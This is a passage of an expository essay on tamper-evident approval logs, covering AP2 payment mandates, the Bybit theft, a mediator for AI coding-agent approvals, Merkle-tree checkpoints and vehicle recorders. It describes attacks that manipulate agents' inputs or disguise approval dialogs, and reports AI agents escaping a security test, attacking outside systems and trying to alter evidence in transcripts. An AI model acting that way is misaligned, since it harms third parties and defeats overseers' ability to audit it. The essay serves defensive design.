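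The fields also have gaps. Creation and expiry times are optional in closed mandates, although the sample mandates that the agent signs have a creation time, an intended recipient and a one-time number in their outer layer. To prevent double spending, AP2 tells the agent not to sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier one. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to, so the duty falls on the agent, which is strange because AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. The documentation also defines payment limits in whole cents, yet one example sets a maximum of 100.50. A program that read the sneaker limit of 20000 as dollars would allow a hundred times what the buyer approved.

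Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one of the five ways of deploying it that they studied. No complete public deployment existed, so they built a test system and demonstrated five attacks covering all eight. An attacker can get a valid signature on a purchase the buyer didn't intend, without forging a mandate, by manipulating product data, tool results or messages between agents before anyone signs.

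AP2 relies on the signed limits to contain the damage from such manipulation of language models, on the assumption that designers cannot prevent it. How well this works depends on what the limits can express. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write, but AP2 has no predefined limit for "close to the main stage", so somebody has to translate the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. If the agent's list includes seats at the back and the buyer approves it without noticing, the agent can buy two of those seats for $990 and every signature will be valid.

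## Showing the approver the action that will be carried out

A buyer who reads the list of concert tickets carefully can notice that the seats are at the back, but only if the screen shows the same list that the key signs. Engineers call this requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that nobody can meet it literally, because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. For example, an Ethereum payment of half a coin contains the number 500000000000000000, and the approver has to trust the program that converts it to "0.5 ETH".

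A trusted display keeps the program that shows the action out of an attacker's reach. A hardware wallet, for example, is a device that holds a secret key and has its own screen and buttons. If a hacked laptop sends it an altered payment, the wallet's screen shows the altered payment. This protects only approvers who read the small screen, and only if the device can display what it is about to sign in a form they understand.

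The system must also bind the approval to the action, so that only the exact action the person approved can be carried out. When the person approves action *A*, the system stores the hash *H(A)*. Before carrying out an action *A′*, it computes *H(A′)* and proceeds only if the two hashes match. The last component in the chain, such as the computer that releases the missile, should make this check, because software could still swap the action after an earlier check.

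Either safeguard can fail while the other works. Even when both work, the action can be based on false information, as in a strike on a bus that everyone believes is a truck.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, Ethereum's currency, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a program on Ethereum that acted only on instructions with three valid signatures. Bybit's staff prepared and approved these instructions through Safe{Wallet}, a free web interface from the company Safe.

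That night Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. Zhou approved it from home in Singapore, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Thirty minutes later the chief financial officer called to tell him all the ether was gone.

The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had altered a file that Safe's servers sent to users' browsers. The security firm Sygnia dated the altered file to two days before the theft, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) found in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the page behaved normally for other customers, but for Bybit's wallet it displayed the routine transfer and sent a different instruction to the signing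 device. After the executive signed, the altered file put the routine transfer back into the record next to the new signature.

The substituted instruction made the wallet run the attackers' code, which changed the address where the wallet looks up its own program. From then on the wallet ran a program that the attackers had written, and they could empty the wallet without any more signatures. The instruction itself moved no money, and because the attackers had named their function "transfer", it looked like an ordinary transfer of zero tokens.

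Requiring three signatures added little protection because all three executives loaded the page from the same servers. Sygnia found the altered code on every computer used for the signing.

The signing devices received the real instruction. Andrew Fierman of the analytics firm Chainalysis says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the executives approved it without verifying the full details on the device. But checking might not have been enough, since some hardware wallets would have shown only a hash. Others would have listed the fields, where the clearest warning was an operation type of 1 instead of the usual 0. Even that was not conclusive, because Bybit had made a legitimate transfer of type 1 on 14 January.

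Binding worked throughout, since the wallet checked the signatures against the instruction and carried out exactly what the executives had signed. The display failed.

### Who was to blame

Bybit (2025) blamed Safe, saying that two outside firms found no sign of a breach in Bybit's systems and that attackers used a Safe developer's credentials to get into Safe's systems and deceive the signers.

The Safe team confirmed that attackers had compromised a developer's machine. But in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the team stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its smart contracts or source code. It called the difficulty of verifying transactions "an ecosystem-wide challenge". According to TokenPost, an unnamed source told the news site CoinDesk that the theft would have failed if Bybit had not "blind signed", which means approving a transaction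 without fully understanding its contents.

These accounts are compatible, since the attackers got in through Safe and Bybit's executives signed an instruction they had not understood. Safe's point about its source code is weakened by the fact that the attackers changed the files on the server, which a review of the published code could not have revealed. The disagreement is about whose job it was to check. A second check would have cost little for a company moving this much money. Zhou later accepted part of the blame, telling The New York Times that he should have paid more attention to this area.

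### What a log of the theft would prove

A flawless tamper-evident log of everything Bybit's executives signed would prove that three registered keys signed the instruction that replaced the wallet's program. It would also wrongly suggest that three executives had agreed to give the wallet away. An investigator with only this log might well suspect them of the theft, because a deceived signer and a dishonest one produce identical signatures.

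Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's records paired the routine transfer with signatures for the other instruction. An auditor who read the entries without checking the signatures would have been misled into concluding that the executives had approved a routine transfer. Checking the signatures would have revealed the mismatch, which is strong evidence that somebody swapped the message. Safe's service now rejects entries with this kind of mismatch.

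Server logs were also inconclusive. On the evening of the theft, Safe announced that no unauthorized access "was detected in the logs". adnanthekhan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, calls this technically true. Rokhy (2025), in *Compromised Developer’s Laptop at the Center of $1,400,000,000 Bybit Heist*, reports that Safe later found the attackers had hijacked a developer's login session. The logs may therefore have recorded the attackers' activity as the developer's.

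The evidence of what the executives saw nearly disappeared. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put clean files back on Safe's server, but Sygnia found the altered code in copies that the signers' browsers had saved. A designer shouldn't count on such copies surviving, so the log should include a screen capture made by something other than the software that drew the screen. Without one, an officer who ordered an unlawful strike could also claim that the console had shown a different target, and the signature would not disprove this.

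### When an AI agent describes its own actions

An AI coding agent writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before running a consequential command, but the agent often writes the description that the developer reads. Researchers have shown that an attacker who controls an agent can make the approval dialog look harmless while a different command runs.

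Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a standard called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** A separate program, the mediator, intercepts the command and describes it from the command itself, ignoring the agent's account.
2. **Faithfulness.** The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as sending data over the network, reading passwords or irreversibly deleting files.
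3. **Trusted path.** The agent cannot draw on the approval screen, cover it or answer in the person's place.
4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run on the strength of that approval.

No program can fully meet the second condition. The mediator can't tell what the command "python3 deploy.py" will do without reading deploy.py, and it may be unable to interpret a compiled program at all. Weng therefore settles for a weaker goal. The mediator reports every danger it can establish and labels whatever it can't classify "uninspectable", so that it never presents a dangerous action as safe.

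The prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyses commands, describes them and checks that the approved command is the one that runs. Weng did not build the trusted path or the mechanism that forces every command through the mediator, so the prototype's results don't show whether an agent could bypass the mediator.

The prototype caught all 22 attacks that Weng had prepared, but Weng puts little weight on this because the same person wrote the attacks and the analyser. Two outside collections provide a better test. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned these into 1,330 commands. tldr contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

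| Prototype's response | Abuses (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Names a specific danger and asks | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marks the command uninspectable and asks | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Lets it run without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The 10.0 percent figure somewhat overstates the danger. Of the 133 abuses that passed silently, 85 only wrote to scratch folders and 8 were harmless actions such as creating a folder. But 21 were real abuses of tools that are normally harmless.

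The two headline figures, 10.0 percent and 87.0 percent, depend on the same list of trusted tools. Commands that use a listed tool run without a prompt unless the analyser recognizes a danger, while commands that use any other tool trigger a prompt. For example, if the list includes a text editor that can also start other programs, developers can open files without a prompt, but any abuse of the editor that the analyser fails to recognize also runs without one. Removing the editor from the list prevents this, but developers are then prompted each time they open a file. With an empty list, almost nothing would pass silently, and almost every ordinary command would be uninspectable.

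Better analysis can help even if the list stays the same. Weng reduced silent passes from 15.0 to 10.0 percent, mainly by extending the analyser to recognize more dangerous writes and password reads. Weng argues that a mediator that only examines commands before they run can't fully avoid the trade-off, and that avoiding it would probably require monitoring programs more closely. The paper reports results for only one version of the list, so it doesn't show how steep the trade-off is.

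The prompts may be a bigger problem than the silent passes. The "uninspectable" label appeared on a larger share of ordinary commands than of abuses, although the comparison is rough because the collections cover different tools. The label is therefore almost no help in distinguishing the two, and people who see it all day will probably start approving out of habit. An auditor should treat approval of an uninspectable command as evidence that somebody agreed to run it without knowing what it would do, so the log has to keep the description that the person saw.

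### Checking on a second device

*How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits after the theft, recommends decoding each transaction independently. A script on a separate, secure workstation computes the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it byte by byte with the hash shown on the hardware wallet. At Bybit the hashes would have differed, because the workstation would have hashed the routine transfer and the wallet would have hashed the attackers' instruction.

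The comparison has to cover the whole hash. Eight hexadecimal characters have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker who can vary some unimportant field could try enough variations to find a match.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) says that thorough checking takes several minutes per transaction and that few users, if any, do it. An exchange has time to do this for a large transfer, but an operator whose order must reach the drone within 20 seconds does not. A weapon would therefore need a second console that decodes the order automatically, preferably with software from a different supplier.

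### Making the signed message readable

A readable format lets the approver check the message on the signing device itself. The Ethereum standard EIP-712 divides the message into labelled fields, but it did not solve Bybit's problem because the dangerous part of the instruction was inside a field called "data". A wallet can't display the meaning of that field without information about how the receiving program will interpret it.

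EIP-7730 fills this gap with a file in which an application's developer specifies how wallets should label and format each field. With the file, a wallet can replace a column of long numbers with "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" (USDC is a digital currency tied to the dollar). As of August 2025, the wallet maker Ledger reviewed each file before adding it to a public registry. Approvers therefore also have to trust the people who write and review the files.

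The attackers' program presumably would not have had an approved file, so a wallet would have had to show the raw data. EIP-7730 would then have helped only if the executives had refused to sign anything unreadable. A cruder decoder that relied on the function's name might have made things worse by displaying a transfer of zero tokens.

A simpler remedy is to limit what a signature can authorize. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a wallet program that could only make transfers and could not run outside code. The attackers' instruction would then have failed even with three valid signatures. A weapon console could likewise accept only orders for one missile at one target, which would also make its screen much easier to design.

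### Confirming on a phone

Google's *Android Protected Confirmation* describes how a phone can show the user a short statement from an app, such as a request to send $500 to Jordan, on a screen controlled by a protected part of the hardware. A signing key can sign the statement only after the user accepts it. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, this gives high confidence in the approval even if an attacker has compromised Android.

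The signature also covers any extra data the app attaches, which the user never sees. Google warns services not to assume that this data matches the statement. A bank should therefore take the amount and the payee from the statement the user read. If the app attached an instruction to send $5,000, the signature would still be valid but would not be evidence that the user approved that sum.

It is unclear how long the feature will last. Ciudad (2024) reported that Google was moving to retire it and it had hardly spread beyond Google's own Pixel phones. A developers' note, preserved in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, gives the cost to phone makers and a lack of interest among app developers as the reasons. Google's developers later reversed that change to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", but OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*,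 which records the reversal, doesn't make clear whether they meant to keep the feature. Google's developer page carried no retirement notice in November 2026. A designer can still use the feature on phones that have it but shouldn't assume that an approver's phone does.

The developers' note suggests keys that work only after the phone has verified its user, though it describes them as less secure than a trusted screen. Malware on the phone could still display the wrong action. But moving approval to a phone helps when the agent runs on a laptop, because an attacker would usually have to compromise both devices. The phone must get its description of the action from a mediator, since otherwise it would display the agent's summary on a different screen.

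## Keeping a log in which later changes can be detected

A record of what the approver read and signed is useful a year later only if nobody has changed it. The approver's signature reveals any edit to a signed order, but not whether someone has deleted an order or replaced it with another that the same person signed afterwards. Detecting those changes requires the chained hashes and outside checkpoints introduced earlier.

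### Three approvals in a chain

Suppose a control station logs three missile orders in one afternoon, and each entry's hash is computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters (a real SHA-256 hash has 64).

| Entry | Original log | Entry 2 replaced | Later hashes recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02, operator 12, track 7 | 3f1a | 3f1a | 3f1a |
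| 2. 14:31, operator 12, track 9 | b8c4 | 60d2 | 60d2 |
| 3. 15:10, operator 15, track 4 | 917e | 917e in the log, but the entries give 05ab | 05ab |

That evening the air force learns that the second missile hit track 8. It gets operator 12 to sign a new order for track 8, dated 14:31, and replaces the real order with it. The new signature is valid, but the second hash is now 60d2. A verifier who combines 60d2 with the third entry gets 05ab instead of the 917e in the log, which shows that something before the third entry has changed.

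The air force can remove the mismatch by storing 05ab. Altering a longer log would not take much more work. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that writing each entry of a chained log took about 48 microseconds, so rewriting a million entries at that speed would take less than a minute. The rewritten chain has no mismatches, so a verifier who has only the chain can't detect the swap.

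If the treaty body received 917e at 16:00, the swap fails, because the air force would need a false log that ends in exactly that hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct one for a full-length hash, so the last hash of a chain works as a checkpoint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the edits but missed the one to the final entry, because there was no later hash to check it against. The nine were detected only because the later hashes were left unchanged, and an owner who recomputed them would have escaped detection every time.

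### Proving one entry without showing the others

Checking an old entry against a chain's last hash requires data from every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash as

*leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)* and *node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)*

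The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Suppose the station logs a fourth order, and the four leaf hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The node above *a* and *b* is *ab*, the node above *c* and *d* is *cd*, and the root is the node above *ab* and *cd*. The owner publishes the root as the checkpoint.

To prove that the second order is in the log, the owner supplies the order and the hashes *a* and *cd*. The verifier hashes the order to get *b*, combines it with *a* to get *ab*, combines that with *cd*, and compares the result with the checkpoint. The air force could use this method, called an inclusion proof, to show a court one order while keeping the other three secret.

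Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the oldest entry in a chain of the same length, the verifier would need about 34 megabytes, even if the chain used only a 32-byte hash of each entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged. When the log had three orders, its root was the node above *ab* and *c*. The owner now supplies *ab*, *c* and *d*. The verifier rebuilds the old root from *ab* and *c*, and the new root from all three. If both match the published checkpoints, the owner has only added to the log. A consistency proof for the log of 1,048,576 entries needs at most 21 hashes.

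Crosby and Wallach built a working log of this kind and described it in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). In a log of 80 million events, the proof that a given event was present took 3 kilobytes, where a chain might need 800 megabytes. The log handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when separate hardware did the signing. It could also delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it had deleted nothing else, which would help a firm that must erase personal data after a fixed period.

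Crosby and Wallach stress that these proofs work only if somebody asks for them. If a log's owner knows that nobody will compare two checkpoints, the owner can rewrite the entries between them.

### Logging on a machine that an enemy may capture

A drone that is out of contact can't send checkpoints to anyone. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a method for such machines, which protects the entries written before an attacker takes control. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The drone and a trusted computer at headquarters start with the same secret key, *A₀*. For each entry *j*, the drone does the following:

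1. It adds the entry to a hash chain, which gives the chain hash *Yⱼ*.
2. It computes *Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)* and stores it with the entry. A MAC is a code that only someone with the key can compute.
3. It computes the next key, *Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)*, and erases *Aⱼ*.

Someone who captures the drone after 500 entries finds only the next key. Because hashes can't be reversed, that key doesn't reveal the earlier ones, so the captor can't alter an old entry and compute a matching code. The captor can delete entries, but headquarters will notice when it next receives the log. After the capture, the captor can write any new entries, and Schneier and Kelsey note that no method can protect those.

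This defence works against an enemy but not against the drone's owner, because anyone who has *A₀* can compute every later key and rewrite the whole log. Giving *A₀* to the treaty body wouldn't help much, because the air force could copy it before take-off, and the treaty body could then forge the log too. A rival state therefore still needs a checkpoint from soon after the flight.

### Timestamps and Certificate Transparency

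The timestamping services described earlier can date a checkpoint, but they don't compare one hash with the next. The air force could get timestamps for two contradictory logs on the same afternoon and decide later which one to produce. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an Internet-Draft (Mih, 2026), therefore treats a timestamp as evidence that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, but not as evidence that it continues the previous one.

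Certificate Transparency is the largest system that checks for continuity. A browser accepts a website's public-key certificate if a recognized authority has signed it. An authority could mistakenly give a thief a certificate for a bank's website. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't order. Chrome and Apple's browsers reject certificates without signed receipts from enough logs. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, extended logging to all its public website certificates, including test certificates, from 1 June 2026.

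A receipt commits a log to including the certificate. Anyone who has the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't provide one, the receipt is evidence that the commitment was broken. An approval system could give operators the same kind of receipt. If an operator's superiors then deleted an order, the operator could prove that the log had accepted it.

These logs have often failed. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log issued a receipt for a certificate it never included. Ayer recommends that logs issue no receipt until they have signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the entry. Ayer attributes six failures to unsuitable storage, mainly databases, and recommends using files that never change once written. Let's Encrypt, another certificate authority,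 planned to shut down its older logs in February 2026 and keep only logs of a newer type, according to Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025).

Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single wrong bit destroyed a log called Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different root from the one the log had published. One bit in the hash of entry 65,562,066 had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, before the log signed its checkpoint. The operator couldn't repair the log, because that would have required finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash.

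In an approval log, the same fault would look like tampering at first. The log's operator reported that the fault was accidental, and Ayer confirmed this by flipping the bits of the correct hash one at a time until one version matched the tree. This evidence is convincing because a real edit would have changed about half of the hash's bits.

The monitor caught the error because it had every entry. An approval log is usually private, so outsiders have only checkpoints and would not discover a damaged entry until somebody asked to see it. Certificate Transparency also has people whose job is to watch the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) reports that Chrome's security engineers take turns handling problems with the logs and aim to respond within 24 hours. Anyone who designs an approval log has to decide who will do that work and who will pay for it.

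### How often to publish a checkpoint

The owner can rewrite everything logged since the last checkpoint until the next one is sent to someone else. Mih puts the time available for backdating at the interval between checkpoints plus the time a witness takes to confirm one. If the station publishes a checkpoint every hour on the hour, and a missile hits a bus at 14:05, the air force has until 15:00 to write an order dated 14:02.

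Frequent checkpoints cost more if the owner publishes them on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the cost for 100,000 entries at one per second, using transactions on a test network and an assumed price of $2,500 per ether.

| Entries per checkpoint | Time the owner can rewrite | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
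| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Publishing a checkpoint after every 100 entries suits a busy software agent but is too infrequent for a weapon. An air wing that fires three missiles a day would take more than a month to reach 100 orders. It should publish a checkpoint for every order. On Ethereum, each would cost about $7, which is trivial next to the price of a missile.

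Checkpoint timing matters most for showing that the approval came before the strike. If one checkpoint covers both the order and the release, an outsider has only the log owner's word for which came first. The checkpoint that covers the order therefore has to reach an outsider before the missile leaves the drone. With a 20-second limit on orders, this is possible only if the station has a working link to the outsider, so the designer has to decide whether a broken link should stop the shot.

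Mih requires owners who publish checkpoints to declare the longest interval between them, so that a late checkpoint is itself a warning. A station that has fired nothing still has to publish on time. Each checkpoint reveals the number of entries, and therefore roughly how many orders the station has given, which is a drawback for armed forces. The owner could add dummy entries to hide this, but Mih doesn't specify how.

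### Cut-off ends and double logs

The first two entries of the afternoon's log form a valid log by themselves, so an owner who wants to hide the third order can present only those two. A checkpoint that covers the third order prevents this, because the owner then has to produce all three entries. For machines without a connection, Schneier and Kelsey propose a closing record, which the machine writes before it erases its last key. If a drone returns without one, somebody may have removed the end of its log. But a drone shot down by the enemy has no closing record either, so a missing record proves little in the cases where a dispute is likely.

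An owner can also fork the log by keeping two versions that share a beginning, one with the order for track 9 and one with the order for track 8, and showing each to a different verifier. Both versions pass every check. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, publishing checkpoints revealed all of these forks, while the chain and the Merkle tree revealed none. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log could deceive Certificate Transparency's auditors in this way.

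The remedy is a witness, an outside party that signs a checkpoint only after a consistency proof shows that the checkpoint extends the last one the witness signed. A witness that has signed a checkpoint for the track 9 log will refuse to sign one for the track 8 log. The witness needs only the checkpoints and short proofs, so the orders stay secret. Because it doesn't see the orders, it can't confirm that an order is genuine or that the station logged every order.

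Using several witnesses makes collusion harder. If verifiers accept a checkpoint only when *N* of *M* witnesses have signed it, any two accepted checkpoints share at least 2*N* − *M* signers. With 10 of 15, they share at least five, so the owner would have to corrupt five witnesses to get two conflicting logs accepted. With 7 of 15, they might share none, and the owner might not need to corrupt anyone.

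This calculation assumes that all verifiers use the same list of witnesses. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that runs a public log of signatures, notes that if two verifiers trust entirely different witnesses, a log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. This could happen to rival states that each trusted only their own witnesses. The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 dedicated witness devices, but one organization, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them.

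Conflicting checkpoints can result from mistakes, so they don't prove fraud. Four of the failures on Ayer's list involved them, and at least three of those came from operators' mistakes. One operator reused a log's key for a test log, another botched a recovery, and a third connected a test log to live data, which broke two logs. An honest air force might also produce conflicting checkpoints by accident, so a treaty should state what follows when a witness finds them.

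### Agreeing on the bytes

A log can also raise a false alarm about tampering. If the control station writes a time as "14:31:00Z" and the auditor's software exports it as "14:31:00+00:00", the meaning is the same but the hashes differ. Log entries therefore need a fixed format, as signed commands do. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* calls for explicit rules on field order, character encoding, timestamps, attachments and redaction.

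Bindschaedler and colleagues use a version of CBOR, a compact binary format, that allows only one way to write each record. Logging an entry took a median of 6.0 microseconds, against 20.3 for ordinary text logging, although the entries had more structure and took up more space. Mih also allows the log to hash a signed record exactly as the system sent it. That is probably the safest choice for approvals, because the owner has to keep those bytes anyway to check the approver's signature.

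### What a public blockchain adds

A public blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, so no single company can easily change it. An owner who writes a checkpoint there gets a public date and a copy that survives if the owner goes out of business. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the distinctive advantage of a blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree in advance on an intermediary they all trust. For example, two firms whose agents deal with each other once may not have chosen a witness before a dispute over payment arises.

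The owner must state in advance which blockchain account publishes the log's checkpoints, since otherwise the owner could keep a second log under another account. Somebody must also preserve the entries, because a checkpoint without them proves only that a log existed. Fees and delays may cause checkpoints to appear on the chain in a different order from the events. Many of the cheaper networks also depend on a single operator to order transactions, and an outage there gives the owner more time to rewrite entries before the next checkpoint is published.

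For states that have already set up a treaty body, a blockchain adds little except protection against that body losing or altering its own copies. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. They didn't test either alternative, so their results show that publishing on a blockchain works, but not that it works better.

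### Recent designs for AI agents

An agent that can access its own log may try to change it. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test and attacked systems at the company Hugging Face. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts. A log on the agent's own machine, with no outside checkpoint, would be exposed to the same attempts.

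Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder stores each action with the policy check, the approver's identity, the prompt the approver saw and the result. With all protections on, the median time per entry was 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. About one entry in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder also had to build the tree and sign a checkpoint. Each entry took 512 bytes, so a million would fill about half a gigabyte. The owner can encrypt each entry with a separate key and give an auditor the keys to only the entries in dispute.

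The approval field can hold plain text, although Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature for real use. Without a signature, the log would preserve only the software's statement that somebody approved the action. Most of the test data was synthetic. The real data consisted of 38 events from a coding agent, none of which was an approval.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a log for agents on a person's own computer. When an action matches a rule, PunkGo holds it, logs the request, and waits for a person to approve or reject it. Logging an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 448 bytes. In eight trials with simulated answers, the approval step added about 3 milliseconds, not counting the time a person would need to decide.

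PunkGo protects the user from the agent but not other people from the user, because someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. Zhang has not yet added outside checkpoints. PunkGo also relies on the agent to carry out the action and report the result, so a false result can be logged with a valid proof.

Like *Mandato*, Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* and Mih's draft specification come without test results. Brömme proposes publishing a checkpoint immediately for important events, such as approvals and data transfers, and grouping routine messages into periodic batches. This would save money, but whoever classifies the events also decides which ones stay open to rewriting for longer.

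## Choosing what a black-box recorder captures and who holds it

Who keeps a black-box recording matters as much as what it captures. Even if the log entry "14:31, operator 12, track 9" is intact, a court may not be able to tell from it what was on the operator's screen. A recorder can supply that video, unless the air force had the only copy and has lost it. A hash in the log would then show only that a recording existed.

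### Flight recorders and the people who open them

An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, the pilots' control inputs and whether the autopilot is on. The data recorder stores the control inputs separately from the movements of the control surfaces, so an investigator can compare what the pilots commanded with what the aircraft did. Regulators decide which measurements it must store, and both recorders have armoured cases that can survive a crash and a fire.

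Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes opens an investigation, and the investigator in charge, rather than the airline, has unrestricted control over the recorders. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from publishing cockpit audio but lets it release a transcript of the relevant parts. Pilots' unions have accepted audio recording on such terms but have opposed the cockpit cameras that the NTSB has recommended since 2000.

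Evidence can still disappear under these rules. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the whole event.

A firm that records its own AI agent usually has none of these arrangements. It decides what to capture, keeps the only copy, and can often refuse to share it until a court orders it to. An air force may use recorders as tough as an airline's, but the Chicago Convention doesn't cover military aircraft, so the air force typically investigates itself. A foreign government whose soldiers died in a strike has no right to the recorder.

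Even an independent investigator may depend on the company it is investigating for data. After a self-driving Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the NTSB relied on Uber for data on how the vehicle had been operating, Fortune (2018) reported. No standard for such data existed, and the US road safety regulator was still working on one with industry groups.

### The recorder required by UN Regulation 157

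UN Regulation 157, from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Each car with such a system must have a recorder, called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which logs events to show whether a person or the system was in control.

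| Kind of event | What the recorder stores |
|---|---|
| Change of control | Activation of the system. Deactivation, and whether the driver used the off control, steered, accelerated or braked |
| Request that the driver take over | The request and its cause: a planned or unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
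| Limit on the driver | Any reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
| Emergency | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder |
| Fault | Severe failure of the system or the vehicle |
| Lane change | Abandoned lane changes. The start and end of a lane change or deliberate lane crossing, generally only if an emergency, a collision or an abandoned change follows within 30 seconds |

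Each entry includes the date and a time to the nearest second, which may be wrong by a second either way. A car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres in a second, so an investigator matching the recorder with a roadside camera may be unsure where the driver took over. The order of events is more reliable, because entries with the same time must indicate which came first. The investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

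When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. A note in the regulation describes a proposal to require space for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but not a hash chain or an outside copy. Anyone with lawful access must be able to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, using the manufacturer's instructions.

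Weapon designers could copy a rule for automated driving systems. The driver can't activate the system unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails on the road, the system must normally ask the driver to take over. A weapon console could refuse to send release orders while its recorder is down, which would make it harder to fire a missile and blame a broken recorder for the missing video.

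### Being in control and paying attention

Suppose a car asks its driver to take over at 14:02:05, the driver turns the wheel and deactivates the system at 14:02:09, and the car hits a lorry at 14:02:11. The recorder shows that the driver was in control at impact. But the driver may have been watching a film until 14:02:08 and then grabbed the wheel without understanding the traffic.

The car collects better evidence than this but doesn't have to keep it. Under Regulation 157, the system must check whether the driver is attentive, for example by confirming that the driver is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. It uses the result to decide how much force the driver needs to override the steering, but the result is not on the list of recorded events. The recorder does store takeover requests that the system made because the driver seemed unavailable. Such a request is some evidence of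 inattention, but the absence of one is weak evidence of attention.

Control inputs have a similar limit. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Investigators can tell from the pedal's position that the driver was accelerating, rather than Autopilot, but not whether the driver meant to press the brake.

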